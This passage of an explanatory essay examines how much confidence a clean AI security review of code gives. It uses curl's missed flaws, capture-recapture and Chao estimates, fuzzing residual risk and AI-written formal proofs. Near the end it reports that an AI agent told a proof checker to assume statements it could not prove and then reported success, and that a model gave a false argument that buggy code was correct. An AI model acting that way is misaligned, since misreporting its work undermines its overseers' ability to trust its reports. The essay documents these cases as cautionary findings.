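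The Mythos scan was also a single run, whereas many people contributed to finding the 45 flaws it missed. Within a few months curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all made with some help from AI. The advisories for June alone credit at least eight other people or teams. AISLE, the most successful of them, found six of the June flaws and at least six of the October ones, which makes at least 12 of the 46, or about a quarter. AISLE's tool had already scanned curl before Mythos did, and those earlier scans had also missed these flaws, or at least hadn't led to their repair.

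The later finds were also mostly minor. Of the 27 flaws published in June and September, the maintainers rated 22 as low and five as medium. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over the last few years more than 90% of all submissions have quickly turned out to be below high severity. He complains elsewhere that AI models now combine options in "crazy" ways that nobody is likely to use, and report whatever goes wrong. In October curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public because the number of reports was overwhelming its maintainers.

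These points are a better defense of the reviewer than a reassurance to anyone who relied on the review. A user of curl in May wanted to know whether it contained anything serious, and it did. A large crowd needed months to find 45 more flaws, which suggests that none of them was easy to find, but attackers can also run many tools for months. If the crowd was needed, a single review of a program like curl can't do the same job, however competent.

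A new invoicing service won't have as many people looking for flaws in it as curl did. If curl had been as obscure, the public record might have ended on 6 May with one minor flaw.

### Firefox, and whether flaws run out

In a single Firefox release in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws that Mythos had found. Mythos found one in curl, but Firefox is a far larger program, and curl had just been checked with three other AI tools. Neither count indicates how many flaws were left, and curl had at least 45 more.

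Mozilla drew the hopeful conclusion from its 271 fixes that defects are finite and that it is becoming possible to find them all. The first claim is true of any single version of a program. Curl 8.20.0, for example, has a finite number of vulnerabilities, and people have now found 46 of them.

But curl's maintainers make about 11 changes a day, and five of the October flaws weren't in the code at the end of April. They came in with the June release, and other people found them within four months. To find every defect, a project has to find them faster than its programmers add new ones, and the fixes also change the code.

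The second half of Mozilla's claim is harder to judge. If curl were running out of flaws, we would expect the finds to become fewer or less serious. The releases in June, September and October fixed 18, nine and 24 flaws, which doesn't look like a decline, although the July pause and the uneven gaps between releases blur any trend. The worst flaw also came late. But when Anthropic's scanner went through curl again in November, the maintainers confirmed only five of the flaws it reported, all of low severity. Serious flaws may be getting rarer, though the maintainers' stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability could also partly explain the result. In May, Stenberg wanted to keep scanning "until they truly stop finding new problems", and in October he saw no end to the reports.

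### Searches by human experts

Human experts can also miss a flaw after years of searching. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of public review, in which cryptographers try to break the candidates. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

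In one way, HAWK should have been easier to clear than curl. It is a compact mathematical design without thousands of combinations of options to test, and its reviewers were specialists who knew what an attack would look like. They found nothing in two years, which was real evidence that HAWK was sound and the best available at the time, but the conclusion was wrong.

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code for security. Mythos found a bug in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Years are a poor measure of how much searching was done, so the bug didn't necessarily survive a longer test than HAWK's. Even in a famous program, a piece of code can get only a few days of close reading in 27 years, perhaps mostly from people who were checking something else. Curl's oldest connection flaw lasted about 25 years in the same way. The owner of a service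 that depends on a library would learn more from how many hours people had spent trying to break the part the service uses than from hearing that the library has been in use for decades without trouble.

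## Can the number of flaws left be estimated?

The curl project learned how much one review had missed because other people kept searching for five more months. The invoicing owner opens in a week and wants an estimate now. Several methods for estimating undiscovered flaws come from biology, where researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake without being able to count them all.

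### Planting known flaws

Someone can measure a reviewer's recall on the owner's own code by planting flaws in it. Suppose a programmer hides 20 serious flaws in a copy of the invoicing service, and the AI reviews the copy and finds 16. Its recall on the planted flaws is 80%, but because 20 flaws are a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Even if the AI had found all 20, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such flaws.

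The AI may also report flaws that nobody planted. If it finds four of those and its recall is 80%, the service had about 4/0.8 = 5, so about one is left. This calculation is useless for a clean report. If the AI finds only planted flaws, the estimate is 0/0.8 = 0, and it would still be zero if recall were 10%. The owner therefore still needs a starting probability. With the gamma prior from the earlier calculation, a clean report from a reviewer with 80% recall leaves a 13% chance of at least one serious flaw. Across the confidence interval, that chance ranges from 4% to 29%.

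The owner would need to plant about 250 flaws to measure recall to within five percentage points. In 40,000 lines of code, that is one every 160 lines, and crowding can lower a model's recall. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the known flaws in C files with one flaw each, 55% in files with three, and 39% in files with nine. The models tested tended to stop after reporting a few flaws. The owner could avoid crowding by planting one flaw in each of 250 copies of the code and having the model review each copy separately. An AI model can start each review with no memory of the earlier ones, whereas a human reviewer would soon have memorized the code.

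Planting more flaws makes the measurement more precise, but planted flaws are probably still easier to find than natural ones. The programmer has to think of each one, and will mostly think of well-known kinds that appear often in AI models' training data. A planted flaw is also usually a small change in one place. If the programmer deletes the line that checks who owns an invoice, the functions for quotes and receipts still have that line, so the omission stands out. A natural flaw may come from a misunderstanding about who counts as staff, which makes all three functions wrong in the same way, so none of them looks out of place.

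The programmer could instead plant mistakes that real people made. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Lionel Briand and colleagues did this to test estimation methods on human inspectors. Briand's team took four documents that set out what a piece of software should do, and put back 15 to 29 defects that the writers had made or that had come to light later. The owner could do the same with the invoicing service by undoing past repairs one at a time. Those flaws would be natural, but somebody has already found them, so they may still be easier to find than the ones that remain.

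Programmers also have tools that plant flaws automatically. Mutation analysis makes thousands of tiny changes to a program, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", and counts how many the program's tests miss. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this gives the best available estimate of the defects that remain after testing. The argument relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests good enough to catch small faults will also catch bigger ones. Even if the hypothesis holds, the number of missed changes can show only that one set of tests probably leaves more defects than another, not how many either leaves. The hypothesis is also about tests that run the program. An AI that reads the code and spots a changed symbol won't necessarily notice a misunderstanding that spans ten files.

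### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating how many flaws reviewers have missed.

Suppose reviewer A finds ten flaws in a program, reviewer B finds eight, and four are on both lists. B found four of A's ten, so B's recall is about 40%. If B's eight flaws are about 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The two reviewers have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six are left. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 10 × 8/4. This method uses A's finds in place of planted flaws, with the advantage that they are natural.

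Stephen Eick and colleagues brought the method to software in 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch. They applied the method to 13 review sessions but couldn't check their estimates, because nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand's team knew how many defects they had put back, so they could check how accurate the estimates were. With too few inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low.

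With two clean reports, the formula becomes 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. Chapman's estimate, a common variant for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. For two clean reports it gives (1 × 1/1) − 1 = 0 flaws, however thorough the reviews were. If both reviewers listed minor flaws, the owner can compare those lists instead. A small overlap would mean that each review missed most of the minor flaws, which is a reason to doubt that either would have caught a serious one.

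### Three models on the same code

Echo, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, published a test in November 2026 that shows both the method and its weaknesses. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reproduces Echo's press release. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 reviewed three widely used open-source projects in the same harness and reported 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121 issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

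The statistician Anne Chao devised a way to estimate the number nobody found from the numbers found once and twice. To see why it works, suppose the code contains N flaws and each of three reviewers has the same independent chance q of finding any one of them. On average:

- no reviewer finds N(1 − q)³ flaws
- exactly one reviewer finds 3Nq(1 − q)²
- exactly two reviewers find 3Nq²(1 − q)

The first quantity equals the square of the second divided by three times the third. So we can estimate the number of flaws not found from the numbers found once and twice, without knowing N or q. For m reviewers, with f₁ flaws found once and f₂ found twice, the number not found is about ((m − 1)/m) × f₁²/(2f₂).

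For Echo's counts, the estimated total is 121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 288. That leaves 167 issues that no model reported, 58% of the total. It also implies that each model found only about a sixth of the issues. With the owner's gamma prior, a clean report from a reviewer with that recall would lower the chance of a serious flaw only from 67% to 56%.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next find will be new. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Counting an issue once for each model that found it, the three models made 143 finds, and 100 of these were issues that only one model found. The estimate is therefore 100/143, or 70%, which means that the other two models missed 70% of what an average model found. A fourth model would follow three others rather than two, so its share of new finds should be lower, and a standard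 correction puts it at 58%. If it found about 48 issues, the average for the first three, about 28 would be new.

Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie takes the small overlap to mean that different models notice different weaknesses, but the counts don't establish that. If three equally good reviewers each found a random sixth of 288 flaws, they would have about 1.3 flaws in common on average, and Echo's three models had one. Three runs of a single erratic model could have produced the same pattern. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that Echo ran each model only once per project, so nobody can separate the differences between models from chance. The security firm SRLabs got a similar result in *beyond fable*. Its four models caught 53 categories of vulnerability in two programs, and only two categories were common to all four. But one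 of the models reviewed only one of the programs, and SRLabs counted categories rather than confirmed flaws.

### How far to trust the figure of 288

Even if every assumption held, chance alone would give the estimated total a 95% interval of roughly 210 to 420. Errors in the counts matter too, because the formula squares the number of flaws found once. In this table, every row after the first shows a hypothetical change to Echo's figures.

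| Counts | Distinct issues found | Estimated total | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Echo published them | 121 | 288 | 58% |
| 24 of the issues found once are false | 97 | 193 | 50% |
| 20 of the issues found once are really 10 found twice | 111 | 182 | 39% |
| The projects had 50, 30 and 20 issues found once, and 5, 5 and 10 found twice | 121 | 361 | 66% |

The second row is realistic. The models had rated 55 of the 121 issues as high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Smith reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 did much less damage than the model claimed, and 13 (24%) didn't work at all. GLM-5.3, one of the models under test, wrote the attacks Echo used for checking. Echo had less reason to test the other 66 issues, which the models had rated lower.

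False alarms are equivalent to what biologists call ghosts, which are nonexistent animals recorded when a laboratory misreads DNA. A ghost is never caught again. Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect on a computer-checked proof, where they had a complete list of which statements used which others. They compared that list with one from a simple text search. The search found only 16% of the uses, which did not harm the estimate, but 18% of its matches were wrong, which made the estimate 22% too high. So when an estimate comes from comparing two lists, a cautious reviewer who misses many flaws can be more useful than a thorough one who raises many false alarms.

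Several models can report the same false finding, however. All three models agreed on eight findings before Echo's filtering, which removed seven of them. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is real, unless the filter was wrong to remove those seven.

Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. This is harder with flaws than with fish, because one model may report a missing check in the invoice page while another reports a problem in the function that the page calls. The table's third row shows what happens if Echo failed to match ten such pairs. Nobody outside Echo can recheck the matching for now. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the company is withholding the projects' names until their maintainers have dealt with the flaws.

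The last row concerns pooling, because Echo published combined totals for three projects. The sum of three separate estimates can never be lower than the estimate from the pooled counts. With the split in the table, the separate estimates would add up to 361, compared with 288 from the pooled counts. Users of any one project also can't tell from a pooled figure how many of the missed flaws are in that project.

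The estimate comes out too high when reviewers search in different places. Suppose the invoicing service has ten flaws in its login code and ten in its payment code. One reviewer reads only the login code and finds eight flaws. The other concentrates on the payment code and finds eight there, plus one login flaw that the first reviewer also found. The formula gives 8 × 9/1 = 72 flaws, but there are only 20. A milder version of this happened in Echo's test. In one project, only Mythos found a flaw that let a 512-byte input crash any service that used the library in a certain way. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for another kind of attack.

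Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a larger example. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Other agents, working alone, found 21, and the team also found 12 of these, or 57%, which suggests a total of about 466. But Anthropic had told the solo agents to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the team's finds were elsewhere. The 57% therefore applies only to the core code, where it suggests roughly 230 vulnerabilities. The share the team found in the rest of the code is unknown and could have been 90% or 10%.

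Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low. If Echo's three projects contained another 500 flaws that none of these models could recognise, the counts and the estimate would be unchanged. More generally, when some flaws are harder to find than others, Chao's formula gives a lower limit on the total rather than a best guess.

The error is largest when the reviewers are copies of one model. In the harness study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, the most consistent model found 83% of its flaws in both of its runs. For every 100 flaws it found, 17 turned up once and 83 twice, so the formula gives less than one flaw left. Yet no model in that study found more than 46% of the program's known security flaws in an average run. Anthropic observed the same uniformity when 30 agents based on one model started a programming project at the same moment, and 18 of them independently gave their branch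 the same name. If two runs of the same review produce nearly the same list, that shows the model is consistent, but it doesn't show that few flaws are left.

An estimate that is wrong for these reasons looks the same as a correct one. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture and recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from several incomplete logs, when the true number was known. When the logs lost actions at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made two of the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the remaining record couldn't show. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider.

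### Random testing

A test that runs the program can also give an estimate, even if it finds no failures. Suppose each request to the invoicing service has a chance p of exposing a stranger's bill. The chance that n requests in a row expose nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the owner's script sends 10,000 typical requests without a leak, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At a rate just under that limit, a service that answers 5,000 requests a day could still leak once or twice a day.

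Fuzzers run a program on millions of random inputs and record the path each input takes through the code, as well as whether the program crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) suggested treating these results as a biologist treats a survey of insects, with each path counted as a species. Paths that only one input has taken are the rare species, and their number indicates how many paths have not been seen yet.

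His example is libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to display pictures. After a day, a fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs without a crash. Ninety-five paths had appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path was 95 in 124.8 million, or about 8 in 10 million. An input that causes a crash nobody has seen must take a new path, so the chance of such a crash, which Böhme calls the residual risk, is no higher than that. These chances are per input. The fuzzer was trying about 1,400 inputs a second, so it would still find a new path about every 15 minutes on average.

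The fuzzer's progress also gives a discovery curve, a graph of the number of paths found against time. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, and Chao's formula estimates its final level. After 24 hours the fuzzer had found about 5,100 paths, and the formula gave an estimate of 107 left. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found nearly 300 more. This fits Böhme's warning that the formula gives a lower limit.

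A curve can also flatten too early. In one of Böhme's longer experiments with the same library, the fuzzer seemed to have finished at about 2,000 paths, then found roughly 500 more after some 65 hours. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer guesses a value that the program requires to continue. A fuzzer that attacked the invoicing service without a valid login would also plateau early, having tested little more than the login page. Some curves don't flatten at all. Anthropic's team of 45 agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so its curve gave no indication of the total.

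The Good-Turing calculation assumes that a fuzzer draws every input in the same way. Most modern fuzzers instead keep inputs that reached new code and make variations on them, so their chance of finding a given error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates of risk are substantially too low for these fuzzers, and that a tester who relies on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

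For fuzzers that do draw every input in the same way, the estimate can instead be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider estimates that count individual pieces of code rather than whole paths. In their example, the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored section and reaches about 1,000 new pieces at once. The Good-Turing formula then gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached something unique, not the pieces of code reached, which gives 3 in 100. In tests on eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth of what it had been. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* points out that few such estimates have been rigorously checked, because researchers rarely know how much of a program a fuzzer could reach.

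These figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and failures it can detect. Fuzzers mostly look for crashes and memory errors. The invoicing service doesn't crash when it sends a customer someone else's bill, so the residual risk could be one in a billion even if every customer could open every bill.

### Very reliable software, and attackers

The rule of three sets a practical limit on what testing can establish. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To support that figure by testing alone, they would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular way around it, in which separate teams write versions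 of the same program and the versions vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion hours. But showing by testing that the failures are independent would require watching for joint failures for about as long as it would take to test one very reliable program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if almost nothing is known about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone who claims after such a test that the program will run for a billion hours is basing nearly all of that confidence on something other than the test.

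The invoicing owner needs far fewer than a billion hours. Suppose the owner would tolerate one accidental leak in ten years. At 5,000 requests a day, that is one in about 18 million requests, so the owner needs about three times as many trials, or 55 million, without a leak. A script that sends 1,000 requests a second could finish them in 15 hours. If those requests resemble what customers send, a run with no leaks would show that ordinary use is very unlikely to expose a bill.

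An attacker doesn't send the same requests as customers. Suppose a programmer forgot to remove a master password of 20 random characters from the login code. The 55 million requests would never hit on it, and neither would 55 trillion. The measured failure rate would be zero and the true rate in ordinary use practically zero, but anyone who read the code could log in as any customer on the first attempt. Böhme gives browsers as a real example. Their makers test them heavily, but at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, Manfred Paul alone broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge.

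The idea of residual risk still applies to some attackers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines it as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better a fuzzer than the assessor finds a vulnerability that the assessor missed. The same reasoning works for AI reviews. Suppose the owner runs the same scan 100 times and every report is clean. By the rule of three, the chance that one more scan reports a serious flaw is below 3%. But an attacker who has the code can also run the scan 100 times. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, the chance that all of the attacker's scans come back clean is only about a half if the owner knew almost nothing beforehand about how often such a scan would report a flaw. The chance is higher if the owner had good reason to think there was nothing to find. If the attacker uses a newer model, the owner's 100 scans are little evidence of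 what it will find.

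## Can an AI prove that a kind of flaw is absent?

A proof that customers can't read each other's invoices would cover every request anyone could send. Unlike the owner's 100 clean scans, it would therefore also hold against an attacker with a better model. The owner could check the proof by machine, without trusting the AI that wrote it. (Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a single program.)

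### How a machine checks a claim of absence

A formal proof starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then works out an argument that the program meets the specification for every possible input. Finding this argument may take years. A small program called a proof checker then checks the argument mechanically and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones.

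Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, includes a puzzle small enough to follow by hand. Suppose an attack is possible only if two settings, x and y, meet all of these conditions:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

Security tools often pass such questions to a solver, a program that searches for settings that meet every condition. If the solver finds some, anyone can try them, but if it reports that none exist, the user has a clean report with nothing to inspect.

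However, some solvers can also write out a certificate, which for this puzzle has two lines. The first is that x must be on, because if x were off, condition 1 would require y to be on and condition 2 would require it to be off. The second is that no settings work, because with x on, condition 3 requires y to be on and condition 4 requires it to be off. Each line lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search. We could try all four combinations for this puzzle, but a real question may involve thousands of settings, too many to try every combination, and a checker can still go through its certificate line by line.

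George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to whole programs in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checks* (1996). They wanted an operating system to run strangers' programs inside its core, where a faulty program could damage everything else. The system published its safety rules, such as which memory a program could read. Each program came with a proof that it obeyed the rules, and the system checked the proof before running the program. The check took one to three milliseconds for their examples, which were programs that filtered network traffic.

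Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code. The operating system's check works no matter who wrote the program or the proof. If someone tampers with either, the check fails or the altered program is still safe. An AI could attach a proof to a clean report in the same way.

### The rule about invoice 1043 as a theorem

The owner's rule is that no customer can read another customer's invoice. It is safer to require that replies to company A don't depend on other companies' data at all. Requiring only that they don't contain another company's invoice would still allow a page that shows A the total of company B's bills.

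Call everything the service has stored at one moment its state. Write s ~ t if states s and t hold the same data that company A may see, whatever else differs between them. The prover then has to show, for every company A:

- If s ~ t, any request from A gets the same reply in s as in t.
- If s ~ t and A sends the same request in both, the two new states are also alike in what A may see.
- If another company sends a request in state s, the new state s′ still satisfies s′ ~ s.

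If two copies of the service differ only in other companies' data, the second and third conditions ensure that no series of requests can make the copies differ in what A may see. By the first condition, A then gets the same replies from both, so those replies can't reveal anything about the other companies' data. Researchers call this property noninterference. The third condition holds for every company, so it also stops A from altering B's bills.

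Suppose the program looks up invoices by number without checking who owns them, and two states differ only in B's invoice 1043, which is for €500 in one and €900 in the other. When A asks for invoice 1043, the replies differ, so the first condition is false and no proof exists. The two states and the request together make a reproducer. If the program does check the owner, A gets the same refusal in both states. The prover needs an argument like this for each of the service's 60 web addresses.

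Trying to prove the rule can also reveal leaks that nobody had considered. Suppose all companies share one sequence of invoice numbers. If A's latest bill is number 1050 and its next is 1057, A learns that other companies issued six bills in between. The proof fails whether or not the rule lets A see the counter. If A may see it, another company's new bill changes it, which breaks the third condition. If A may not see it, the number on A's next bill still depends on it, which breaks the first. The owner has to number each company's bills separately or write an exception into the rule. Bills that one customer sends to another also need an exception.

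Even a correct proof wouldn't protect the owner from everything:

| What could still happen | Why the proof doesn't prevent it |
|---|---|
| A learns that a bill exists because the refusal takes longer | The rule covers the content of replies, not their timing |
| Someone downloads a backup from the cloud storage | The download doesn't go through the program |
| A thief reads B's bills with B's password | The program treats the thief as B |
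| The database returns the wrong company's records | The prover assumed that the database works as documented |
| An attacker takes over the server through a flaw in a library | The prover assumed that the library is sound |

### The record of verified software

Researchers have been proving real programs correct for nearly two decades. One of the best known is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

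NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind seL4, presented a noninterference theorem for seL4's 8,830 lines of C. The theorem doesn't cover timing, and it applies only if hardware devices can't access memory directly. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) announced in August that the proof of confidentiality was also complete for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that such proofs "can never be absolute", because they cover only the leaks that the hardware model can represent.

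CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine code. It comes with a proof that the machine code behaves as the C code requires. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers with random C programs, and in 2011 reported more than 325 bugs in total. They found some in CompCert's unproved front end, but none in its proved optimisation passes, even after about six years of processor time.

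Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

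Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes a similar pattern in HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux that he helped develop. The library has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code.

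Bhargavan also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, his company's newer library. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Those four weaken the assurance that verification provides, though whether they contradict Bhargavan's claim depends partly on whether a specification counts as verified code.

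In another case, ten AI agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer removed the theorems and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on to run.

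In all these cases, almost none of the bugs were in proved code with a correct specification. A proof is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean report, but only for the code it covers. Users can't tell from the word "verified" which part of a library that is.

### When "provably secure" designs fail

Ross Anderson, who devised the example of Paddy and Brian, was more pessimistic and collected security proofs that had failed, including one of his own. He had used a formal logic to show that an electronic purse accepted only genuine, recent payments, but later found that the design didn't properly tie together the two halves of its encryption key.

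The best-known case of a flawed security proof is OAEP, a method of mixing a message with random data before encrypting it. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a proof that OAEP would be secure with any encryption function of a certain type, and companies adopted it during the dotcom boom. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap that nobody could close for every function of that type. OAEP survived because RSA, the function people used it with, has a further property that the original proof didn't rely on.

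A proof checker would have rejected the OAEP argument at the gap, but it wouldn't have helped with another of Anderson's cases, which involves SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In 2002, researchers proved that SSH's encryption was secure, but their model left out the field that gives the length of each message. In 2009, others broke the encryption through that field.

Anderson thought such failures were common because people who work on proofs share habits about what to include, and many errors involve things they leave out. His cases show how proofs fail but not how often, because he chose them for having failed. Most of his examples were also proofs about designs, written for human readers, rather than machine-checked proofs about running code.

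### What AI has changed

By late 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to write. In September, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers, working with the firm Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

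Nobody had to write new specifications, because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which are short programs that call the library. The researchers' system turned each test into a theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test finishes without a crash or memory error. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant whose checker verifies them, so nobody needs to read them. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. It found hundreds of bugs this way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

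Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. Their example is a small library that opens a piece of data, reads from it in chunks and closes it. The test reads only once before closing the data, and a proof can show that this sequence never goes wrong. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte piece and then asks for 40 more, the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. An ordinary program can trigger this flaw even though the proof about the test is correct.

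The team proposes replacing each test with one that makes every permitted series of calls, and has published such tests for 29 libraries. The resulting theorems are harder to prove because they cover series of any length, so the team has released them as challenges. For the invoicing service, the equivalent of the narrow theorem would cover only a customer who logs in, opens one bill and logs out.

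The theorems also apply only to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few web servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip's company believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete program on the more common x86 processors.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. Two encryption schemes and an SSH prototype took about 16 hours of his supervision and €150 in model fees. One of the schemes took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for similar work. He estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but this rests on that single comparison. For most of the software, the agents proved only that it wouldn't fail while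 running, for example by reading outside a table, and not that it computed the right answer.

Some errors got past the proofs. In the SSH prototype, the agent swapped two inputs in the procedure for making keys. No specification covered that procedure, so the checker accepted every proof. The prototype completed its opening exchange with another SSH program, but the two couldn't exchange encrypted messages. In another project, the agent couldn't prove some statements, so it told the checker to assume them and reported success. Philipp caught this by reading the work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before they rely on Lean code that an AI wrote.

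The checker can also be wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how Lean's checker accepted a false "disproof", written with an AI's help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. A week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp reports defects in three proof checkers, and in several solvers that sometimes returned "no solution" when there was one. He recommends using two separately written checkers, so that a false proof has to get past both. The false disproof in Lean did get past two checkers, but that required a different bug in each.

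A specification can be useful even without a proof. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, had proved that a design would never accept a payment whose sender couldn't cover the fee. The program based on that design still had a bug, which crashed a computer on a test network. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug by reviewing the program. When the researchers gave the model a formal specification of the faulty function, it first produced a false argument that the function was correct. It found the bug after they asked it to look for a counterexample.

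### Memory-safe languages

A programming language can also guarantee that a kind of flaw is absent. In Rust, a memory-safe language, the compiler rejects a program unless it can establish that certain memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it, can't happen. The programmer doesn't have to write a specification. The guarantee doesn't cover sections the programmer has marked "unsafe", or libraries in other languages that the program calls.

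Stenberg estimated how much this would have helped curl, which is written in C. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026, he judged that a language such as Rust would most likely have prevented 14, or 17%. He opposes rewriting curl, but his estimate is consistent with curl's own records, in which about a sixth of the flaws in the April version were memory errors. But the count may understate the benefit, because the high-severity flaw curl fixed in October was a memory error of the kind Rust is meant to prevent.

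Rewriting a program also carries risks, and the figure of 67 holds only if the new version adds no flaws. In November, somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust for $8,600. The rewrite took about three weeks. The curl project fixed about 200 bugs in that time, and the copy has none of those fixes.

The owner of the invoicing service would probably gain little from switching to Rust. Most languages for writing web services are already memory-safe, and a program in any of them can omit the check for who owns invoice 1043.

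### Judging the specification instead of the code

With a proof, the owner no longer has to judge 40,000 lines of code, but must still judge whether the specification is right and whether its assumptions hold. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a firm that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that this has become the hard part, now that AI can do much of the proving. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will do it well. He argues that programmers used to accepting whatever an AI suggests will be the weakest link when it asks them to approve a specification.

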